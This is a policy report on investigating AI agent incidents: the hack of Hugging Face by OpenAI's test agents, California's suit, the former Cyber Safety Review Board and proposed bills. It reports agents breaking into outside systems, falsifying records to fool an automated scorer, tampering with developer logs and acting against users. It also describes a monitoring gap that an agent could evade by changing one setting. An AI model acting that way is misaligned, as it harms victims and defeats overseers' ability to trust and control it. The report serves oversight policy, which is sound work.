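The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, about the value of the credits that METR used in six days. Headwaters Wire reports that the complaint attributes roughly 17,600 hostile actions to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Counting each of those as a violation, the same calculation gives $88 million. The court might instead count misleading statements.

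For a company of OpenAI's size, the orders may matter more than the penalty. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could make OpenAI improve its monitoring of agents and add other safeguards. He also thought that discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened.

Discovery could reach the internal warnings and management decisions that METR agreed to leave alone. But it is a slow way to learn lessons, and other companies might never see the results. Myrow, who has covered many cases against technology companies, thinks lawsuits can reveal a good deal about what goes on inside those companies if the parties don't settle before trial. The Uber operator's guilty plea had much the same effect as a settlement. Lawyers in a civil case look for evidence that helps their side, so a cause of the incident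 that suits neither party may get little attention.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that California seemed to be singling out one company over a problem that all the big AI developers had found. This is partly true, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems broke into places they should not have. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

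But other companies' failures have no bearing on whether OpenAI misled the public about its own monitoring. California also may not stop at one company. Bonta said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

Pusateri also said that since July the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published a separate independent report, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

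The independent report is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to share information about the agents. It does not show whether the safeguards were adequate before the hack or whether the repairs have worked, because OpenAI and METR had agreed to exclude both subjects. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before it was published and did not check its claims. People can credit a company for much more than an outside review examined, which is a good reason for reviewers to state their exclusions as prominently as these did.

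No court has yet ruled on any of the state's allegations.

### Why the hack was not reportable in California

California's law on AI incidents, SB 53, played little part. Pho reported that state officials judged the hack to be below the law's reporting threshold. No public account of the hack describes the deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage that most parts of the law's definition of an incident require.

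One clause covers models that deceive their developers in ways that point to a higher risk of catastrophe. Whether it applies here is less clear than it may have seemed in July. The agents falsified some of their records, and at least a fifth of the agents in METR's collection showed a clear interest in doing so. But in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents always said they aimed to fool the automated scorer, not a person. One could argue that the clause applies because a company's scorer is part of its monitoring, or that it doesn't because cheating on a test is very different from hiding a catastrophe. The officials' reading is defensible, but a law on AI incidents should give a clearer answer when hundreds of agents jointly attack another company.

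The state would have learned little from a report under SB 53, because OpenAI soon published more than the state's short form covers. It mattered more that the state never learned of the other incidents through routine reporting. Bonta's office had to open an investigation to learn that there had been more than 80 losses of control, and it still has few details of them.

Bonta did not bring a separate claim under SB 53 either, even though it lets him penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. He relied instead on general laws about business conduct and nuisance, which cover harm to outsiders more directly but were not written for AI testing.

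### The October dismissals

On 9 October, between the subpoena and the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, published that month, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

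Korbak says that OpenAI said it objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. A company may reasonably limit what employees show to outsiders, and an employee who works with an outside evaluator could break such a rule in good faith. Judging between the accounts would require knowing what information was shared and what the policy allowed.

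Whoever is right, the dismissals could make inquiries like METR's harder. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to METR in August, and METR praised them as forthcoming. Employees who now believe they could be fired for a careless conversation with an evaluator will be more guarded. The three dismissed researchers said in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. In its lawsuit, California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up.

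SB 53 protects staff who go to the attorney general or a federal authority, but it does not clearly protect those who talk to METR, which is trying to find out what went wrong. An OpenAI researcher with doubts about a test may therefore be safer taking them to an enforcer than to METR.

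## The US Cyber Safety Review Board and the bills to replace it

After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI picked its own reviewers and negotiated what they could examine. The US government once had a standing panel for such reviews, the Cyber Safety Review Board. In its best-known report, published in 2024, the board found that Microsoft's poor security had let Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025. Since the hacks of summer 2026, members of Congress from both parties have introduced bills to create a successor.

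### A part-time board without subpoenas

President Biden issued an executive order in May 2021 to create the Board, modelled on the US transport safety board. It began work in early 2022 inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), with support from CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. An executive order was a quick way to set up the Board, but a later president could undo it just as quickly. Only Congress could give the Board subpoena power, and without it the Board had to rely on companies' cooperation.

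The Board had 15 members in January 2024, and all of them had other jobs. Some were officials from bodies such as the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Justice Department. Others, including the deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google, worked in the technology industry.

Biden's order required the Board to review the SolarWinds attack first, in which Russian hackers hid malicious code in software that federal agencies and many companies used. The Board never reviewed it. Its first report covered a flaw in Log4j, a free software component used around the world, and its second covered Lapsus$, a hacker group that extorted well-known companies.

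### The proposal to put the Board into law

The department asked Congress in 2023 to make the Board permanent and give it subpoenas. The draft, DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), never became law, but it sets out in detail how a review body for cyberattacks might get its evidence:

1. The chair asks a company or person for documents or testimony.
2. If the response is inadequate, the Board's federal members consider a subpoena, which needs a two-thirds majority of those voting. Members from outside government can recommend one but can't take part in the discussion or the vote.
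3. If the recipient ignores the subpoena, the chair can refer the matter to the attorney general, who can ask a court to enforce it.

Companies had a good reason to respond at the first step. Anything they handed over voluntarily would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and nobody could use the submission itself as evidence in court. Federal, state and local governments also could not base an enforcement action against a company solely on information it had volunteered. None of these protections would apply to material the Board obtained by subpoena. The company's existing records would remain available to other investigators.

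The 2023 draft gave prosecutors much more freedom than regulators. Any federal agency could use volunteered material to investigate or prosecute a crime arising from the incident, provided it did not disclose the submission itself. That makes sense when the company is the victim and wants the hackers caught. It works less well for AI companies, because in the Hugging Face case the company with the best records, OpenAI, was also running the agents that carried out the attack. Under the draft, OpenAI's answers could probably have helped prosecutors build a criminal case against it, but California's attorney general could not have based his civil suit on those answers alone.

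The draft also reserved seats on the Board for the Justice Department and the FBI. A company that gave the Board a candid account would therefore be giving it to people from the agencies that might prosecute it, without a formal referral. British air accident investigators, by contrast, keep a pilot's interview from the police.

Two other provisions would have limited the Board's independence from government. It could not have subpoenaed federal, state or local bodies, so it would have needed their voluntary cooperation to find out whether an agency had contributed to an attack. The homeland security secretary would also have appointed every member, with no restriction on dismissing them.

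### The argument at the 2024 hearing

*The Cyber Safety Review Board* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2024) is the record of a January 2024 hearing with three witnesses. All three thought the Board could be useful, but they disagreed about what had to change before it received subpoena power.

Tarah Wheeler, who ran the security company Red Queen Dynamics, opposed giving the Board subpoena power in its existing form. She thought that industry members could appear to be using subpoenas against competitors, and that officials could use them to regulate indirectly. She wanted Congress to fund an independent civilian agency with full-time investigators and subpoena power. To illustrate the problem with the existing Board, she asked senators to imagine an air crash inquiry run by the head of the aviation regulator, Boeing's chief pilot and an executive from Delta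 Airlines.

John Miller, speaking for the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of 80 large technology companies, said it was too early for subpoenas because CISA was still writing rules on which cyberattacks companies must report. He also feared that subpoenas would damage CISA's cooperative relationship with industry. Excluding company members from the vote did not fully satisfy him, because companies would still appear to be subpoenaing their rivals.

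Trey Herr, of the Atlantic Council think tank, supported subpoenas as an ordinary tool for any investigation in which companies have profits to protect. He answered Miller's point about the reporting rules by comparing incident reports to the labels on folder tabs, and said the Board's job was to supply the contents. The AI reporting laws that California and New York have since passed support his point, because the first report they require can be a few sentences long.

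Herr was less worried than Wheeler about conflicts of interest. He argued that a board whose members had no possible conflicts would know too little about the systems it was investigating. He suggested a core of full-time members, with substitutes of similar expertise for anyone who had to stand aside. He pointed out that government has conflicts too, because officials certify and buy systems that later fail.

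Conflicts of interest would be even harder to avoid on a board that investigated AI companies. Many of the people who understand how an unreleased model behaves in testing are employed by a handful of competing companies, several of which have had similar incidents. If the Board had reviewed the Hugging Face hack, an expert from Anthropic or Google would have had a stake in the findings, and excluding all such experts would have left few people with recent experience of the work. Hiring full-time staff who had left the industry would be better, though a government agency would struggle to match AI companies' pay.

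The witnesses agreed more on how to choose cases. Miller and Herr both wanted the Board to publish its criteria and preferred reviews of specific incidents to general studies of hackers. Herr distinguished between independence in choosing a case and independence in investigating it. A board that controls its investigations can still miss the most important incident if a minister decides which incidents it investigates.

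Miller also wanted more protection for evidence than DHS had proposed. His members thought that anything the Board acquired, whether volunteered or not, should be exempt from use in lawsuits and enforcement. Companies would then have less reason to cooperate early, since they could refuse, wait for the subpoena and get the same protection. The exemption might also prevent enforcers from using existing records.

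Senators also questioned whether the Board was worth having. Maggie Hassan counted at least 14 government bodies that already reviewed cyberattacks. Wheeler said the first two reports had mostly told organisations to update their software and use better login security, advice the industry already knew. She wanted the Board to trace the steps that led to each failure. She cited as an example a British report on the 2017 WannaCry attack, which came out within about six months and explained how organisations could protect themselves against similar problems.

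Richard Blumenthal asked how to get anyone to follow the Board's advice, since even the transport board's recommendations are often ignored. Herr proposed that Congress require two or three of the most relevant agencies to consider the Board's reports and explain their response. The Board's second report had already had some effect, because the Federal Communications Commission cited it in a warning to mobile phone companies about criminals who hijack customers' numbers.

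### The Microsoft report

Three months after the hearing, the Board published a review that answered many of Wheeler's criticisms. It examined a Chinese group's break-in to Microsoft's email service in May 2023. The hackers got into the email accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

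The intruders got in with a stolen signing key. When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a digital pass and signs it with a secret key so that its other computers can check that the pass is genuine. Anyone with the key can make passes for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

The Board found several errors behind the theft. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it long before 2023. The company had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage, and it had not yet built a system to replace them automatically. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw allowed it to access government and business accounts.

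State Department staff, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion in June 2023. They noticed it because the department paid extra for detailed activity logs and had written its own alert for unusual access to mail. Customers with the standard service had no comparable logs.

The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul. It found that other large cloud companies had safeguards Microsoft lacked. It also criticised Microsoft for telling the public in September 2023 that hackers had probably found the key in data from a crashed computer. Microsoft later realised it had no evidence for this, but did not correct the statement until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it.

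The report made 25 recommendations, some to Microsoft and others to the cloud industry or the government. The Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan with deadlines for security reforms, and to consider delaying new features until the company had made real progress. It also asked cloud companies to give customers basic security logs at no extra charge.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. By then, Microsoft had told staff to put security ahead of other work and tied part of senior executives' pay to security. The report was not the only reason for these changes, because Microsoft had started a security programme in November 2023, five months before the report. In January 2024 it also disclosed that Russian hackers had got into its executives' email, which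 would have given it another reason to improve security.

The review weakens the case that a board needs subpoenas to produce a critical report. But Microsoft sells software to much of the federal government, so it had good commercial reasons to cooperate that a company with no government customers might not have. Subpoenas also would not have settled the biggest open question, how the hackers obtained the key, because Microsoft did not know either and had not kept the relevant records.

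Having industry members also did not stop the Board from criticising a large technology company. Adkins, whose employer competes with Microsoft, stood aside from the review. Her replacement as deputy chair, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, another Microsoft competitor, but had left it several years earlier. Microsoft could have used these connections to attack a harsh report. To the Board's credit, the argument after publication was about Microsoft's security.

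### The end of the Board

The Board's next subject was Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government that had broken into American telephone networks. In January 2025, just after President Trump returned to office, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board, which had not finished the review.

Four Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Ron Wyden, Richard Blumenthal and Elissa Slotkin, later asked the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, to restore the Board. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*, they called the Board vital to national security and cited the Salt Typhoon attacks. The autumn 2026 bills would instead create new boards with different names.

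If Congress had passed the department's 2023 draft, the new secretary could still have replaced the members, but the department would have had to keep a board. England's health investigator had similar protection. When ministers tried to move its functions into the regulator, they needed Parliament to change the law.

### Two bills for a new investigation board

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, followed with the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. Johnson's *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026) and a summary by ExecutiveGov give the fullest accounts of Markey's bill. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* and Infosecurity Magazine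 describe the ROOT CAUSE Act.

| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Independent, coordinating with the commerce secretary | Inside CISA |
| Members | Five, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms for five years; no more than three from one party | The bill sets rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| Subjects | Major cyber incidents, near misses, widespread weaknesses and gaps in federal oversight | Major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI or cyber terrorism |
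| Access | Subpoenas | The bill sets rules on access to information |
| Enforcement power | None | None |
| Openness | Public reports with findings and recommendations | Published criteria for choosing cases, and regular oversight by Congress |
| Stage | Introduced in the Senate | Introduced in the House |

#### What would start a review

The ROOT CAUSE Act would require a majority vote of the board to open an investigation. This would offer some protection against a secretary who wants to avoid an awkward subject, unless the secretary has chosen most of the members.

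Markey's board would concentrate on incidents that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure. The invented ambulance case would clearly fall within that focus, since hospitals count as critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face hack is less certain. The government treats information technology as a critical sector, but it is debatable whether a platform for sharing AI models counts as critical infrastructure.

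Some other incidents of 2026 would be harder to fit, such as the June break-in by OpenAI's agents at an Australian government statistics portal. OpenAI discovered the break-in in August, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company told his government only on 10 September, in a message to a general email inbox. An American board would learn a lot from the case, but the computers belonged to a foreign government. A law based on where the agent came from, as well as whose computers it reached, would cover such cases more clearly.

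Markey's bill is broader in one important respect, because it expressly covers near misses. It would also set up a voluntary, anonymous reporting system, much like NASA's for aviation, for events that could have disrupted important services or exposed sensitive information.

#### Access and the use of evidence

Markey argues that the public has been learning about the hacks piecemeal, from companies with little incentive to disclose their failures. He would give the board subpoena power, though California's experience with OpenAI suggests that the board would sometimes have to go to court to enforce its subpoenas. The bill also provides for engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts, whom the board would need to understand the material it received.

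Both bills would bar their boards from deciding who was legally at fault. The board in Markey's bill would operate separately from regulatory reviews and enforcement actions. Even so, prosecutors might be able to obtain a board's interviews, and plaintiffs might be able to quote its report. The US transport board, for example, doesn't assign blame, but it published the Uber safety driver's statement.

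The two accounts of the ROOT CAUSE Act differ on liability. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, while ExecutiveGov reports that nobody would face liability based on the board's findings. The protection ExecutiveGov describes would limit what courts and enforcers can do with the findings, rather than just what the board can write, so it would matter far more to a company deciding how openly to answer questions.

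Referral raises a similar problem. Suppose a board investigating the ambulance case found a message in which a manager ordered staff to delete the logs. Even with no enforcement role, the board could pass the message to the Justice Department if the law allowed it, much as the Dutch euthanasia committees refer adverse findings. But a law can separate the board from enforcement without specifying whether it must report the manager, may do so or must stay silent. The 2023 draft did clearly allow federal agencies to use what the Board learned to prosecute crimes.

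#### Who could dismiss the members

Markey's board would be harder to get rid of than the old one because its members would have fixed terms and would not answer to the head of a department. But fixed terms do not guarantee that members keep their seats. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown from the transport board, although the statute provides for removing members for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

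The ROOT CAUSE Act would place the new board in the Department of Homeland Security, which dismissed the old one. The secretary could not abolish the board without Congress, but could leave it short of staff or money. The board might also have to review its own department's conduct, because CISA, which is part of the department, receives reports under the October 2026 practices on AI control incidents. If a company reported a near miss to CISA, got no response and then had a serious incident, the board would have to examine what CISA had done with the report.

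Housing the board in CISA also has advantages. The agency already has technical staff and working relationships with companies, so a board there could probably start sooner than one built from nothing. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) noted that inquiries into air crashes and oil spills can last years, which is a strong argument for giving the board permanent staff wherever it is housed.

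### Other bills on AI risks

Several other proposals would make AI companies report incidents, undergo audits or give the government access to their models. These measures could give an investigator evidence, but they are different from finding out why a particular incident happened.

Senator Warner's bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. Its members would include at least one chosen by each of the commerce secretary, the director of NIST and the director of CISA (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The board would write evaluations and best practices, and the attorney general would enforce a separate duty on companies to give access to their models. This keeps the experts out of enforcement, but they would work on preventing incidents in general. In the ambulance case, they might publish better advice on isolating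 test networks without establishing why nobody acted on the engineer's warning.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, which combines incident reporting with independent audits. It would require large AI developers to undergo the audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI companies in these areas.

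Trahan proposed a major change on 19 November. According to her summary, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the revised bill would let states keep laws that protect the public more strongly and would override only weaker ones. A week later, she had not published the new text. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the revision as creating a regulator in the Commerce Department but setting no binding federal safety standards. An auditor or regulator might uncover an incident while checking a company's compliance, but the company would have good reason to be cautious with both.

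Transformer also covers two stricter proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Those evaluators might be the first outsiders to notice an incident, but they could also share some of the blame if they were working there when it happened.

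Two bills from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, deal with incidents more directly. His AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of designated models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity, including theft of model weights and attempts by a model to evade human oversight. Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours and could share reports with law enforcement where appropriate, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Unlike California's law, the bill covers stolen weights even if nobody has been hurt. But prosecutors might see the reports, so a company's lawyers would have the same reason for caution as in New York.

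Moran also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report incidents to DHS within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

Lieu and Moran introduced the kill switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, but Broadband Breakfast's account suggests that the bill would not cover the hack. A reportable incident must happen outside structured testing and involve a system that the company offers to others. OpenAI's agents were being tested and ran mostly on an unreleased model. The testing exclusion is presumably meant to spare companies from reporting every alarming thing a model does in a controlled experiment. An exception limited to tests that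 stay inside the company's own systems would do that without excluding the hack.

| Proposal | Main function | Would it investigate incidents? | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's bill | Independent investigation board | Yes | Introduced in September |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | Investigation board inside CISA | Yes | Introduced on 18 November |
| Warner's bill | Evaluations, best practices and access to models | No | Text released in July |
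| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, audits and a regulator | Only as part of regulation | Introduced in July; revision proposed on 19 November |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Not its main purpose | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators inside companies, and liability | Not its main purpose | Discussion draft |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reports to the Commerce Department | No, it would collect reports | Introduced |
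| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown powers and reports to DHS | No, it would collect reports | In the House Homeland Security Committee |

### The change of Congress

Any of these bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Lieu wants his bill passed before then. The others are at an early stage, and the House Homeland Security Committee was still planning hearings in December.

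The next Congress may be more interested. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Incoming committee chairs have promised many investigations of technology companies. At a hearing on the AI hacks reported on 2 December, Democrats called for new security rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

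Congressional committees can investigate AI companies and already have subpoena power. They can question executives in public about decisions that METR agreed not to examine. But committee members answer to voters and parties and have only a few minutes each to ask questions, and an executive who fears a lawsuit will prepare for the hearing with lawyers. At the 2024 hearing on the Cyber Safety Review Board, one senator used his time to question Miller about chatbots that encouraged suicide, a serious subject but unrelated to how to investigate a cyberattack.

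## How review and enforcement could be divided for frontier AI

Review bodies in transport, health care, cybersecurity and AI give very different answers to the five questions about triggers, access, evidence, findings and control.

| Review body | What triggers a review? | What can it compel? | Who else may use its evidence? | What effect do its findings have? | Who controls it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
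| US transport safety board | A duty for aircraft accidents, its own choice for road crashes | Records, testimony, access to the site | Other agencies; damages suits cannot use its report | Advice; the transport secretary must reply within 90 days | The president nominates members and the Senate confirms them |
| English health investigator | Its own choice, or the health secretary's direction | Records, equipment, and answers that don't incriminate the witness | Almost nobody without a High Court order | Advice; recipients must reply | The health ministry sponsors it; Parliament sets its status |
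| Dutch euthanasia committees | Every doctor's report | A file from the doctor | Prosecutors, after an adverse finding | Clearance normally ends the case | Ministers appoint members for four years |
| Dutch late-termination committee | Every doctor's report | No medical data without the parents' consent | Prosecutors get its opinion on every case | Weighty advice; prosecutors decide | Ministers, by regulation |
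| EU scientific panel on AI | Its own suspicion of a risk | Nothing directly | The AI Office | An alert that the AI Office may act on | The European Commission chooses members |
| US Cyber Safety Review Board | Major cyber incidents, without published criteria | Nothing | Justice Department and FBI officials were members | Advice | Homeland Security, which dismissed them all |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI's invitation | Nothing | A state can demand the originals from OpenAI | Published findings, no recommendations | OpenAI decides whether to invite them again |

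Legislators could draw three designs for AI from these examples. In the first, a *separate investigator* finds the causes of harm and publishes advice, while regulators and prosecutors run their own cases. The US transport board and the English health investigator work this way, and so would the boards that Senator Markey's bill and the ROOT CAUSE Act propose.

A *filter committee* receives every report and decides which ones the enforcer sees, as the Dutch euthanasia committees do. To copy this for AI, a legislature would first have to create a penalty for an offense such as letting an AI agent break into someone else's computers. It would then exempt companies that reported the incident and had met specified standards of care. The committee would judge whether a company had met those standards.

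An *advisory panel* gives its opinion to an enforcer, which decides every case. The Dutch late-termination committee and the EU's scientific panel are examples. METR's inquiry fits none of the three designs, because the company under investigation set the terms.

### What is different about AI evidence

Most of the evidence about an AI incident is on the developer's servers, whereas much of the evidence about an air crash is at the crash site. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what an investigator needs: logs of everything the agent read and wrote, including its written reasoning; records of how the developer trained and changed the system; and details of the tools the agent used, such as a browser or a payment account.

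Some of these records are soon deleted. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage altogether. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police. If a customer's agent did something similar and it took as long to notice, logs kept for only 30 days would already be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an incident is more likely or would do more damage, such as when an agent has access to a user's accounts.

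The developer's control of the evidence is a particular problem for a filter committee. The Dutch committees can decide most cases from a file because a second doctor has seen the patient and a pathologist has examined the body, but an AI company's file would contain only the company's own account.

Evaluators working inside an AI company could provide a second, independent review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitored its own agents. One monitoring system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool, so an agent could avoid it by changing a single setting. An outside reviewer reading an incident file would probably not have known to ask about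 this gap.

An investigator may also need to run the agent again to find out why it acted as it did, because the remedy depends on the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that takes a destructive action. If the model was just confused, a simple rule that blocks such actions until a person approves them should be enough. If it was deliberately working against its developer, it will get round the rule, and the developer needs a stronger and more expensive remedy.

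To tell these apart, investigators can change one condition at a time and see what the agent does. They need the exact version of the model, its settings and the software around it. They also need a lot of computing time, because an agent doesn't do the same thing on every run. If it misbehaves once in 200 runs on average, investigators need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

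METR would go further. It wants outsiders to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for signs of similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For the most thorough inquiries, it suggests experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes. A month after making this proposal, METR could not even query the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

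This need favours whichever body already has the legal power to use a model. In the EU, the AI Office has that power, so an advisory panel working for it could help rerun an incident now. A new, separate investigator would need legislation to get the same access.

The agent may also have tampered with the developer's records, as Wijk and colleagues found in the Hugging Face case. The victim's records are a useful check because the developer doesn't control them. A separate investigator or an enforcer with subpoena power could compare the two sets of records, but a filter committee that relied on the developer's file could not.

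AI companies will be reluctant to give outsiders access to their model weights and training methods. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators work on company premises under supervision, with limits on what they can take away and contractual cooling-off periods. Under their proposal, the company could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions.

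A contract can't solve every problem with secrecy. Charnock and colleagues warn that once a company shares board minutes or incident reports with an evaluator, others may be able to compel their disclosure. A statute could prevent this, which is a reason to have a separate investigator whose evidence is legally protected, as in England. Enforcers can also be required to keep trade secrets, but a company that gives documents to an advisory panel may be giving them to the people who could fine it.

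Experts without ties to the developers are scarce. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. To address this problem, Governor Gavin Newsom's expert panel asked California in November 2026 to consider having state officials assign evaluators to companies.

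Such ties would do the most damage on a filter committee, where a lenient vote closes the case and normally nobody else reviews it. An enforcer can reject an advisory panel's opinion, but only if the enforcer's own officials know enough to disagree. A separate investigator would need the most full-time experts.

The number of incidents is another difficulty. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and OpenAI later told California about more than 80 losses of control in testing. The plan for England's health investigator was to complete about 30 full investigations a year. At that rate, OpenAI's cases alone would take almost three years.

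A filter committee would handle these numbers best because, as in the Netherlands, it could meet only to discuss the few difficult reports. A separate investigator would have to choose a few cases to investigate, and would need at least a short report on every case to choose well.

AI incidents also cross borders easily, as OpenAI's break-in at Australian government websites showed. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI has suggested that companies training models abroad could meet its proposed requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

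Investigators who are separate from enforcers could probably exchange evidence across borders more easily than enforcers could, provided each country promised to protect what the others sent, as in aviation. A filter committee works badly across borders because prosecutors in one country could still charge a company that a committee in another had cleared.

### Where the proposals disagree

GovAI made seven recommendations in September 2026. It called for broader compulsory reporting, a trial of safe harbours, and independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. It also called for more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it, rules on what data developers must preserve, and follow-up to ensure that companies fix failures and the industry shares the lessons.

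METR agrees about independence but asks less of governments. It wants AI companies to log their incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts. Companies could start without waiting for a law, but they would decide which incidents were serious and how much to disclose. METR could not examine OpenAI's safeguards during its work there, which is a good argument for GovAI's compulsory version.

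*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, by Alejandro Ortega, proposes that one government agency handle both review and enforcement. Before releasing a model, a company would write a "national security case" setting out its evidence that the model is not a serious threat. Any event that weakens a claim in this document would count as an incident, and the company would have 24 hours to report it. The agency would coordinate the emergency response, investigate the cause with access to the model, and order all relevant developers to make changes.

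Ortega illustrates this with a criminal who uses an AI system to send convincing fraudulent emails to employees of an electricity grid. The company reports it after six hours, and the agency warns the grid. Twenty days after the report, the agency starts looking for the cause. It finds that the criminal had used a new method to get past the system's safety filter, and requires developers to test their models against that kind of attack before release.

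This is faster than waiting for a regulator to answer a separate investigator's recommendations. But Ortega acknowledges that companies would have a reason to claim as little as possible in their national security cases, so that fewer events would count as incidents. He suggests that the same agency could review these documents before release. The agency might then have to investigate an accident that its own approval had helped cause. His scheme also covers only publicly released systems, so it would have missed most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

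Wei and Heim's framework has seven parts: a system's purpose, who sends and receives reports, what kind of incident it covers, how close an event must come to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens afterwards. They don't recommend a single design, but their doubts about combining learning with accountability count against Ortega's single agency.

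Not all the evidence Wei and Heim collected favours keeping enforcers away, however. US railways copied the confidential reporting system that NASA runs for aviation, and NASA ran the railway version too. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined, so having a trusted recipient was not enough to make most of them take part. One study also found that when states made companies report data breaches to their attorneys general, identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because the prospect of enforcement made companies more careful, even if it also made them less frank.

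Two British parliamentary committees disagree about how many bodies should handle review and enforcement. Under the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the AI Security Institute, which now tests models by voluntary agreement, would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could pause dangerous training or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

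This is close to the advisory design, with the institute as the panel. The committee wants mandatory incident reporting, but the ten gaps it identifies do not include the lack of an independent accident investigator.

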